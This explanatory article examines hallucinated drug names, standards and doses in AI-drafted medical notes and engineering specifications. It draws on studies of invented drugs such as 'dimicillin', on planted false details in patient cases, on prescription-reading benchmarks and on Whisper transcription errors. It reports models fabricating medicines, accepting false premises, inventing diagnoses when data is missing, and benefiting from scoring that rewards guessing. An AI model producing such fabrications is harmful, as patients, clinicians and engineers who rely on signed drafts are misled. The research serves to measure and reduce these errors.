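# Whether AI drafts in medicine and engineering can be trusted when they contain invented drug names and standards

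## What invented names and standards are, and why language models write them

Large language models are programs that generate text from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing. Doctors now use them to draft consultation notes, discharge summaries and medication lists, and engineers use them to draft specifications and design reports. The drafts usually read well, but some name a medicine that does not exist, or a technical standard that nobody published, in the same tone as the correct sentences. The professional who receives such a draft has to decide which parts to rely on, which parts to check, and what to check them against.

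The false parts of an AI draft are usually called hallucinations, meaning text that a model states as fact although it is false or has no support in its source. Medical researchers sometimes use the term more broadly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any misleading medical content that a model generates.

A false name does most of its damage several steps after the model writes it. In a clinic, an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note) includes a list of medicines in its draft. The doctor reads and corrects the note, then signs an attestation, a recorded statement that they have reviewed it. The note becomes part of the patient's record, where the pharmacist or the next doctor sees a signed document. The process in an engineering office is similar. One engineer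 asks a model for a draft specification, a colleague reviews it, a licensed engineer seals it, and a contractor orders materials from it. Review is meant to remove errors, but any that remain carry the signer's authority, so later readers have less reason to doubt them than the reviewer had.

### Four errors that look alike on the page

Whether a reviewer is likely to notice an error depends a good deal on the type of error. The examples in the table are all made up. "Dimicillin" is a fictitious drug that Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented for an experiment in *What's in a Name?*

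| Error | Medical example | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier: a drug name, standard number, clause or table that does not exist | A medication list includes dimicillin | A specification cites clause 14.6 of ISO 9001:2015, a standard that has only ten clauses |
| Misapplied identifier: a real name, standard or clause, cited for something it does not cover or say | A note gives ampicillin, an antibiotic, as the treatment for the influenza virus | A report cites ISO 9001:2015, which covers quality management, as evidence that a door resists fire |
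| Real identifier with false content | A note turns a 500 mg dose of paracetamol into 5,000 mg | A specification cites the right standard for S235 structural steel and gives its yield strength as 325 megapascals instead of 235 |
| False-premise acceptance: the user names a nonexistent thing and the model treats it as real | A doctor asks for the usual dose of dimicillin and the model supplies one | An engineer asks for a summary of clause 14.6 of ISO 9001:2015 and the model writes one |

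An invented drug name or standard number is the easiest of these errors to catch, because a register lookup, an automatic check against an authoritative list, should find no match. An invented clause is harder to catch because lists of standards don't include clauses, so somebody has to open the document. A misapplied identifier passes the lookup because the name is real. A real identifier with false content also passes, so the reviewer has to compare the dose or table value with the source. False-premise acceptance is harder to catch because the mistake began with the user, who may also be the reviewer, and the draft repeats it with supporting detail.

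Researchers also divide hallucinations by what they conflict with. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input, and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data or with reality. If the doctor said "500 milligrams" and the note has 5,000, the error is intrinsic, and checking the note against the recording will reveal it. An invented drug name such as Dimicillin in a new treatment plan is extrinsic, and can't be caught by checking the recording.

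### The build of drug names and standard numbers

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives an active substance a generic name, called an International Nonproprietary Name, which is separate from any manufacturer's brand name. Many of these names contain a drug-name affix, a standardised part that shows the drug's class. Ampicillin, for example, ends in -cillin, like other antibiotics in the penicillin family. The rest of the name mainly distinguishes the drug from others in its class.

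This naming pattern is easy to imitate. Mo and colleagues made up drug names by putting meaningless but pronounceable beginnings in front of real endings from an American Medical Association list of 655 affixes. They then searched Google for each name to confirm that it was not an actual drug, because they could not tell from the word's form alone. The affix also suggests what to write next. In their tests, a real affix on an invented name was enough to make models describe properties of the whole drug class.

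Standards have designations that contain even less information. "ISO 9001:2015" gives the publishing body (the International Organization for Standardization), a number, and the year of the edition. A national body that adopts the standard adds its own prefix, so the British version is BS EN ISO 9001:2015. ASTM International, an American standards body, puts a letter for a broad group of materials before the number. ASTM C921, the standard at issue in an AI-written insulation specification discussed later, follows that pattern. The year is easy to overlook, but it matters because new editions add, move and remove clauses, which can make a previously correct citation wrong.

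The naming systems for drugs and standards have rules for what a valid name must look like, but a writer can't tell from those rules which of the possible names have been assigned. A drug name or standard number therefore combines a regular pattern with a choice that is close to arbitrary, and a hurried reader notices the pattern.

### Why models produce false names

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often only parts of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats. It does not check the result against a list of licensed medicines or published standards unless a developer has connected the model to a register. In the training text, "ISO 9001:" is mostly followed by one of a few years, so the model gives those years a high probability. When a standard's number is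 rarely cited, many years fit the pattern about equally well, and the software still has to pick one.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets to show what a program can and can't learn. With enough labelled pictures, a program learns to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the animals' birthdays, no program could learn to predict them, because the pictures give no information about the dates. Spelling and matching parentheses can be learned from examples, as telling cats from dogs can, and language models seldom get them wrong.

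The formal version is in a paper by three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they make the generous assumption that the training text has no errors in it. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. They then set up a test made half of valid training examples and half of errors drawn at random, and ask which are which. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result links the two tasks:

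rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

The two subtracted terms are usually small for the facts that matter here. |V|/|E| is small when each right answer has many wrong alternatives, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. The other term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining reduces it. So if nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones of the same form, the model must generate false ones. The bound applies to any program fitted to a distribution of text in this way, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

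For arbitrary facts, they argue that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that models rarely get country capitals wrong because capitals recur throughout the data.

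Neither paper measures invented drug names or standards, but their results apply fairly directly. Well-known names such as ampicillin and ISO 9001 are like capitals. A clause in a little-used standard, or a value halfway down one of its tables, is much more like a birthday, so false entries should be more common there. The fit is imperfect because the theorem treats facts as independent, while an affix in a drug's name makes its class partly predictable. The 2026 paper has an example close to an invented identifier. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, three popular models gave three different wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

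*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, defines a fact as any statement that the source documents can contain. A wrong citation that many specifications copy from one another would count as a fact under that definition, although an engineer would judge it against the published standard. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming clean data, and it treats errors in the training text as a further cause of false output.

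### Scoring, and the objection that models can abstain

False statements originate in pretraining. Developers then train models further, partly to remove them, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks used to compare models work against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

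They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty for an error is one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9. The right threshold depends on the use. According to the 2026 paper, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

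The algebra shows what maximises a score, but not how much of the false text in present-day models comes from scoring rather than from ignorance or poor training.

The lower bound on errors need not hold for a model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues agree. They confine the bound to pretrained models and note that a database that answers a fixed set of questions and returns "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Cossio calls hallucination inevitable, citing a theorem from *Hallucination is Inevitable*, an earlier paper by other researchers. Much of this disagreement is about how to define hallucination. In the theorem as Cossio states it, every input has one correct output and any other output is a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one too. For drafts of this kind, the definition that permits abstention is the useful one, because a doctor who finds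 a blank where a drug name should be has more work to do but has not been misled.

Models differ in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

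Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to make models abstain when unsure, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions on each of four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

### How often current models answer wrongly

The most useful current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that counts errors and abstentions separately. It is designed to test recall together with the ability to abstain, and the testing company Artificial Analysis runs it. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The published "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right,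 and it does not measure how many such questions there were.

In the October 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of its answers right. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a false one roughly two thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% right, 5% wrong and 36% unanswered or partly answered. A reviewer would probably prefer Gemini's mix of answers, although it leaves more gaps to fill.

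Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. In the September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%. A model can get a rate that low by answering almost no questions.

Scores have still improved quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 20, which means it answered about 37% incorrectly. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the later scores are, if anything, harder to achieve. But newer models don't always hallucinate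 less. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the earlier Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic's tests of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave similar results. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's system card for the model, it answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

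These numbers are poor estimates of what a doctor or engineer will find in a draft. Test questions are deliberately hard, while a routine note mostly mentions common drugs. Anthropic ran its tests without web search or other tools, but a drafting product may have access to a drug database or a library of standards. The September edition of the Artificial Analysis benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and engineering, but another language model wrote them and each requires a short answer. A headline score on such questions does not measure how many standards a model invents, whether it accepts a nonexistent drug that the user has named, or whether a note matches the consultation it came from. The medical literature does not provide a single figure for these either. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education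 and healthcare* found 21 sources, five of them empirical, and did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

An error rate per question also understates the risk per document. If a model gets 99% of citations right and its errors are independent, a specification with 40 citations has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one false one.

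## Tests with drugs that do not exist

Questions about real drugs can't show what a model does when a drug doesn't exist, as happens when a doctor mistypes a name or asks about a medicine that a patient half remembers. Researchers have therefore made up drugs and asked models about them. Mo and colleagues, who invented dimicillin, ran the most detailed of these tests. They examined whether a familiar ending is enough to make a model treat a word as a medicine, and how much models rely on endings when they write about real drugs.

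### Real, fake and nonsense names

For each of the 655 affixes, the researchers matched the fake name with a real one and a nonsense one. They matched dimicillin, for example, with ampicillin and with dimiglimto, which keeps the invented stem (the part before the affix) but replaces -cillin with a meaningless ending. The invented stems are the same length as the real ones and appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary, so a model is unlikely to have learned anything about them. If a model responds differently to dimicillin and dimiglimto, the -cillin ending should be the cause.

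The researchers then set two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the model answers "What is dimicillin?" by picking one of four options: a definition of the drug class that the affix implies, definitions of two unrelated real drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, which is closer to what a doctor or patient might type, the model gives a free-text answer on whether dimicillin is effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each answer by whether it treated the name as a real medicine. Its labels matched human ones in 92% of 300 sampled cases.

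The test covered ten models. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are lighter versions of commercial models, and Llama 3.1 70B is a large open model from Meta. The other six are small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three of these, MedGemma, HuatuoGPT and Meditron3, had extra training on medical material.

### What the models made of dimicillin

Models accepted fake names more readily than nonsense names in both tasks. They tended to choose the antibiotic definition for a name like dimicillin or to describe it as a treatment for bacterial infections.

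Larger models did worse on the multiple-choice task. Llama 3.1 70B and the two Gemini models chose the class definition for fake drugs more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did, presumably because they have learned the meanings of more affixes. In the open-ended task, the medical models did worst. Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT often treated real, fake and nonsense names all as valid medicines. Both are versions of a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was less prone to the error, so the medical training probably caused it. A hospital that picks a model because it is "medical" may get one that is worse at detecting drugs that don't exist.

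Asking whether a drug suits an infection implies that the drug exists, so the open-ended questions encourage the error. Mo and colleagues therefore also asked "What is dimicillin?", with no medical condition or answer options, and the effect remained. They also attached real drug affixes to everyday words. Models tended to treat words like "tablecillin" as medicines and make up properties for them, even though "table" should have been a strong hint that the name was invented.

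It is less clear how many affixes have this effect. The researchers tried each affix with ten meaningless stems on two of the small models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's main text says that few affixes produced the effect consistently, while an appendix describes consistent effects in OLMo as widespread. In both accounts, the effect was strongest for the endings of drugs, many of them cancer drugs, that inhibit particular proteins (PARP, EGFR, KRAS and MEK). These endings imply a very specific mechanism, which gives a model a lot to write about.

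Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat. Models prompted to think through the evidence and give a short rationale rejected more of the fake and nonsense names, but also slightly more real drugs. That seems a good trade for a drafting tool, because a doctor can quickly confirm a real drug that the model has flagged, whereas nothing in the list marks a fake one that gets through.

The wording of an answer does little to help a reader tell real drugs from fake ones. Only 1.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's open-ended answers that accepted a fake drug expressed any doubt, compared with 5.0% of its answers about real drugs. Doubt was far more common in Meditron3's answers, but it too appeared more often for real drugs (41.9%) than for fake ones (33.6%).

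The false answers also contain a lot of true pharmacology. Two annotators, one with medical training, checked 70 answers that treated a fictitious drug as real. In 31%, every claim was true of some real drug. Another 47% mixed such claims with fabricated ones, and 21% had no traceable claim. The model often presented the fake name as another name for a real medicine. A reviewer who checks such an answer may therefore find that much of its pharmacology is correct but describes a different drug.

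### How much of an answer comes from the ending

Tests with fake names show that an affix can be enough to produce an answer, but not how often models rely on the affix for real drugs. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared a model's response to a real name with its responses to versions of the name that keep only the affix, only the stem, or neither.

Each response is a probability p. In the multiple-choice task, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, and in the open-ended task it is the probability of "Yes" rather than "No". The scores are:

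affix score = (p(affix only) − p(neither)) / (p(real) − p(neither))

stem score = (p(stem only) − p(neither)) / (p(real) − p(neither))

holistic score = (p(real) − p(affix only) − p(stem only) + p(neither)) / (p(real) − p(neither))

The denominator is the total difference the real name makes compared with nonsense. The affix and stem scores give the share of that difference each part produces by itself. The holistic score is the remaining share, which appears only when the right stem and affix occur together. It is the best sign in this method that the model has learned something about that particular drug.

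Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.90 for the real name, 0.75 when only the affix is real, 0.20 when only the stem is real, and 0.10 when neither is. The difference between the first and last is 0.80. The affix score is 0.65/0.80, or 0.81, the stem score is 0.10/0.80, or 0.13, and the holistic score is 0.05/0.80, or 0.06. The scores always add up to 1. The 0.90 looks like knowledge of the drug, but the probability would only fall to 0.75 if the stem were replaced with gibberish.

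The researchers repeated the calculation with ten sets of made-up replacements for each of 653 real drugs, after dropping two with irregular names. They first set aside drugs for which the real name made no reliable difference. These "no signal" drugs were those for which the average of p(real) − p(neither), minus one standard deviation, was 0.1 or lower. They called a remaining drug affix-dependent if its affix score was at least 0.1 above the other two scores.

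They ran this analysis on three small models. The percentages below come from their counts, with rounding.

| Model and task | No signal | Affix-dependent | Whole name (holistic) | Stem or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, multiple choice | 59% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended | 51% | 12% | 26% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 38% | 32% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 40% | 17% | 29% | 15% |
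| Meditron3-7B, multiple choice | 37% | 31% | 23% | 8% |
| Meditron3-7B, open-ended | 73% | 6% | 15% | 7% |

None of the models had a dominant whole-name signal for more than 29% of the drugs. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo, concludes that the model shows no real sign of knowing the drugs in the "no signal" group, which make up more than half of the list. The multiple-choice results support this conclusion, since OLMo chose the correct definition for only 21% of those drugs and Qwen for 13%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The conclusion doesn't hold in the same way for the 73% of drugs in Meditron3's "no signal" group. In open-ended questions, Meditron3 treats almost any string as a medicine, so it answers "Yes" to both real names and nonsense. It fails to tell them apart, but may still know something about many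 of the drugs.

The list is also harder than an ordinary medication list. Of the 653 names, 37 never occur in OLMo's training text and another 85 occur fewer than 100 times. Models should do better on common medicines, but the evidence for this is limited. Ai2 reports that answers depended more on a drug's affix the rarer the drug was in the training text, but the correlation was weak in the multiple-choice task (−0.21) and close to zero in the open-ended one (−0.06).

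There is a case for letting models infer a drug's class from its affix, since affixes are meant to signal the class. OLMo picked the correct class 74% of the time for affix-dependent drugs, almost as often as for drugs with a strong whole-name signal (76%).

Errors appear when the question is about the individual drug. Antazoline, an antihistamine, had an affix score of 2.27 in OLMo, meaning the ending by itself raised the probability more than twice as much as the full name did. The model described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is what the similarly named naphazoline does. For seliciclib, it gave targets, trials and evidence from other cancer drugs ending in -ciclib. Its descriptions of zolpidem and minocycline, which had high holistic scores, were broadly right. Errors like the one about antazoline are likely to be more common in real drafts than invented names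 such as dimicillin, and a register lookup won't find them.

Asking a model to explain its choice doesn't reliably expose the guess either. The researchers asked the three models to explain their answers for 70 affix-dependent drugs. OLMo chose the correct definition for 56 of the real names and mentioned the ending in three of those explanations. Qwen mentioned it in three of 51, and Meditron3 in one of 65. With the matching fake names, where the ending was the only clue, OLMo mentioned it in 12 of 26 cases, but Meditron3 in only two of 42.

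### Where the ending takes effect inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching tests which parts of this computation cause an answer. The experimenter runs the model on one name, saves the activations, and copies those from one layer and token position into a run on a different name. If the answer changes, that layer and position affect it.

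Mo and colleagues copied activations from fake names such as dimicillin into runs on nonsense names such as dimiglimto, using 168 cases and 56 affixes. In both OLMo and Qwen, this had large effects at the last token of the drug name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt, in later layers. So the model seems to combine the affix with the rest of the name early on and use the result later to choose an answer. Activations from names with a real stem and a meaningless affix had much less effect.

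For affix-dependent drugs, copying from the fake name shifted the answer nearly as much as copying from the real one. For drugs with a strong whole-name signal, copying from the real name shifted it clearly more. These results support the division based on the scores, using a different method.

The researchers could also strengthen or weaken OLMo's reliance on the affix by pushing its activations along a single direction, which they found with a trained procedure. At the strongest setting in layer 8, pushing one way changed the model's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the fake names it had confidently accepted. Pushing the other way changed its answer to the class definition for 76% of those it had confidently rejected, and pushing along a random direction did almost nothing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix the problem inside a model. But the test used only fake names,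 so it does not show how many real drugs the repaired model would reject, and developers would have to repeat the work on much larger models.

### False premises that don't depend on the name

An invented name can look plausible for reasons other than a drug-like ending. *Drug or Pokémon?*, a preprint by Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), found that models mistook the names of Pokémon, creatures from a Japanese game series, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. Few Pokémon names contain a drug-name affix, so the list itself is more likely to have misled the models. This is a concern for AI scribes because they draft such lists.

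In 2025, Omar, Nadkarni, Klang and colleagues published a broader test with planted falsehoods. They wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians validated the cases. HealthDay's examples include a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The planted details were not drugs, but the error, accepting a false premise, is the same.

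Omar and colleagues tested six models on the cases under three conditions: with standard settings, with a short warning in the prompt, and at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable token. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Temperature 0 made no significant difference, which makes sense if the false detail comes from the prompt and not from a random choice among tokens.

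Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, quotes a team member as saying that the warning cut errors nearly in half, but the average figures show a cut of a third. Even with the warning, GPT-4o elaborated on nearly one planted detail in four. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but a doctor can't treat it as a check. The rates also come from tests in which every case contained a planted detail, so they are of little use for estimating how often false statements occur in ordinary notes.

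The style of the surrounding text also has an effect. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, which describes a later study from the same institution, reports that a model can repeat a made-up recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care, because models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. An ending like -cillin has a similar effect within a single word, making an invented name look like that of a real drug.

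A model may go along with a request about an invented drug because it can't be sure that the drug doesn't exist, but models also comply with illogical drug requests when they know enough to reject them. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 50 pairs of brand and generic names that the models could already match almost perfectly. They asked for text that treats the two names as different drugs, along the lines of explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 of 50 cases.

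Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the model to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 requests and gave the right reason. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests with suitable refusals, after which it refused all 100 requests in a separate test on cancer drugs, up from 12. Like step-by-step reasoning, this training made the model somewhat too cautious. It complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and a retrained Llama 3 8B complied with 12. The prompt that asks for recall can only help if the model has the relevant fact, and there is no such fact about dimicillin.

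### Drug names that models make up unprompted

In all of these experiments, the prompt contained the false name or detail. A model might also add a nonexistent drug when a doctor dictates only real ones, but there is little evidence for this.

The most direct report comes from Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*. In April 2026, they gave 480 questions from the 2024 Chinese pharmacist licensing examination to ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi 2.6, Qwen 3.5 and Doubao 2.0. All five passed, scoring from 72.5% to 89.6%. In their discussion, they write that several models fabricated drug names, dosages or adverse reactions when answering obscure or detailed questions.

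That remark is a single sentence with no counts or examples. It also fits poorly with the study's design, because the prompt told the models to output only the letters of the options they chose, which left them no opportunity to invent a drug. Perhaps some models ignored the instruction and added explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't say so. The observation is plausible, given what the theory predicts for rare facts, and it comes from pharmacists who would recognise a false name, but it can't be used to estimate how often models invent drugs.

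The standard example of an invented drug, "Penmerol", is hypothetical. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a version of the paper by Kim and colleagues, uses it in a table of hallucination types, where a model that recommends the drug illustrates fabricated medical content.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Zstate AI, provides better numbers from a task closer to clerical work. It tested four recent models on photographs of 200 real handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Without access to a drug database, each model had to fill in a form three times for every prescription, giving each drug's name as written and its active ingredient. Indian prescriptions usually give only the brand name, so the model has to supply the ingredient from memory.

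The researchers counted it as a medication fabrication when a model added a medicine that wasn't on the prescription or gave the wrong active ingredient for a prescribed one.

| Model | Medication fabrications per reading | Accuracy score on medicines | Blank fields filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 55% | 17% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.74 | 49% | 9% |
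| Claude Opus 5 | 0.92 | 47% | 21% |

The models made about three to four medication fabrications for every four prescriptions they read. The last column covers every field that the doctor had left empty, including those unrelated to medicines. It is perhaps the clearest measurement of spontaneous invention in any of these studies, because the models filled in values that nobody had suggested. GPT-5.6 was the most accurate on medicines but also made the most medication fabrications. Muse Spark made the fewest but was the most likely to leave out things that a human could read.

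These figures include more than nonexistent drugs. Somil and colleagues say that wrong ingredients were more common than wholly invented medicines, but they don't give the split. A wrong ingredient may well be a real drug that belongs to a different brand, which makes it a misapplied identifier. An added medicine may be real too. Models also have trouble getting from a product's name to its contents outside India. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that they rely too much on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs. Poor handwriting adds to the error rate, so typed records would presumably give lower figures.

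Other recent reports of unprompted errors also describe false statements about real things. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, which compared models' advice to people with HIV on their medicines, includes errors about real drugs. For example, Doubao advised a gap of two hours between rilpivirine and antacids, when the guidelines require four. ChatGPT said that patients could take ainovirine with meals, although the official instructions require an empty stomach.

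Models also invent information when key data is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which researchers left out the medical image that a question depended on. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases. This falls somewhere between the two kinds of error, because the prompt implied that an image existed but the model invented the entire diagnosis.

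On this evidence, a reviewer of an AI-drafted medication list has more reason to worry about a real drug listed in error than about an invented name, unless the model's input already contained a wrong name. A misspelling in a referral letter or a misheard word in a recording can cause this, and in those cases the experiments with planted names fully apply.

### Which models the results cover

Most of these results come from models that are old, small or both. Chen and colleagues used the GPT-4 and Llama 3 families, and GPT-4o did best in the test by Omar and colleagues. The newest models that Mo and colleagues asked about dimicillin were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, neither of which was its developer's strongest at the time. The software company Respan reports that a 2026 follow-up to the planted-detail test found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, worse than the 53% for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 figure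 needs some caution because Respan's account is second-hand.

The prescription test covers the most recent models of any study here, but its prompts contain no made-up names. As of early October 2026, no published test with invented drugs appears to cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. These models may well do better than those already tested, because some newer models decline to answer far more often when they are unsure, and the reasoning that made the small models more cautious is now routine. But the larger models in the dimicillin experiment were easier to mislead on multiple-choice questions, and the two medical models that did worst had more medical training than the general model they came from.

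Hospitals can test a system themselves instead of waiting for published results. The researchers who ran the planted-detail test suggest, according to Mount Sinai, that hospitals, developers and regulators test systems with made-up terms before clinical use. Anyone can run such a test in an afternoon, using a few dozen invented names and the same product and settings the doctors will have. The test should also include real but rarely used drugs, to measure how many the system wrongly rejects.

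## Invented text in medical transcripts and summaries

In most AI scribes, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Either program can add something that nobody said, even when the doctor mentions only real drugs. The best-known examples come from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022.

### Whisper and "hyperactivated antibiotics"

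For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran the first large outside test of Whisper's transcripts. They used nearly 40 hours of English interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and with a control group. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments, averaging about ten seconds, and ran each through Whisper twice in spring 2023.

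Transcribing the audio twice exposed the invented text, which changed between runs while the correct text stayed much the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, since this method misses inventions that were the same both times.

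Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful because they contained violence, false details about people, or phrases that imitate broadcasters and websites. Some of the invented text would be awkward in a medical record, such as the remark about somebody's "handicap" that Whisper added after a speaker recalled his wife making a doctor's appointment.

In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that Whisper had invented a medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics", in one transcription. The article lists the phrase right after examples from the Koenecke study, which Schellmann co-wrote, but the phrase isn't in that paper. If it does come from the same recordings, the speaker was taking part in a research interview, not seeing a doctor.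 The example shows that a speech recogniser can make up a medicine, but not that an invented medicine has reached a patient's record.

OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the scribe had transcribed 7 million visits. The company required clinicians to edit and approve each note. It also erased the original audio, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

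Burke and Schellmann also collected much higher figures from people who use Whisper. One researcher found hallucinations in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected. This figure is easier to reconcile with Koenecke's 1.4% than it looks, because each meeting contains many segments. If 1% of ten-second segments contain invented text and the errors are independent, a 17-minute recording has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

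### How silence turns into words

Older speech recognisers had one component for sounds and another for language. Whisper is end-to-end, meaning a single model converts audio directly to text. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* argues that this makes hallucinations more likely, because no dictionary or other linguistic constraint restricts the transcript. However, a dictionary might not have prevented "hyperactivated antibiotics", because both words exist.

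Like the language models described earlier, Whisper writes one token at a time, choosing each one based on the audio and the words already written. Clear speech narrows the choice to a few plausible words. A pause or noise contains almost no information about the next word, so if the model keeps writing, it continues with whatever usually followed similar text in its training data. This would explain why Whisper ends some segments with "Thank you for watching!", a common closing line in online videos.

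Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe this as a grounding failure, in which the audio no longer guides the transcript adequately. They studied two other recognisers by skipping parts of the network that processes the sound. Skipping the last block changed the transcript of nearly every utterance, while skipping blocks in the middle had little effect, so the connection between sound and text seems to depend heavily on the last block. They present a failure there as a precondition for hallucination, but not as a full explanation of the hallucinations that occur naturally.

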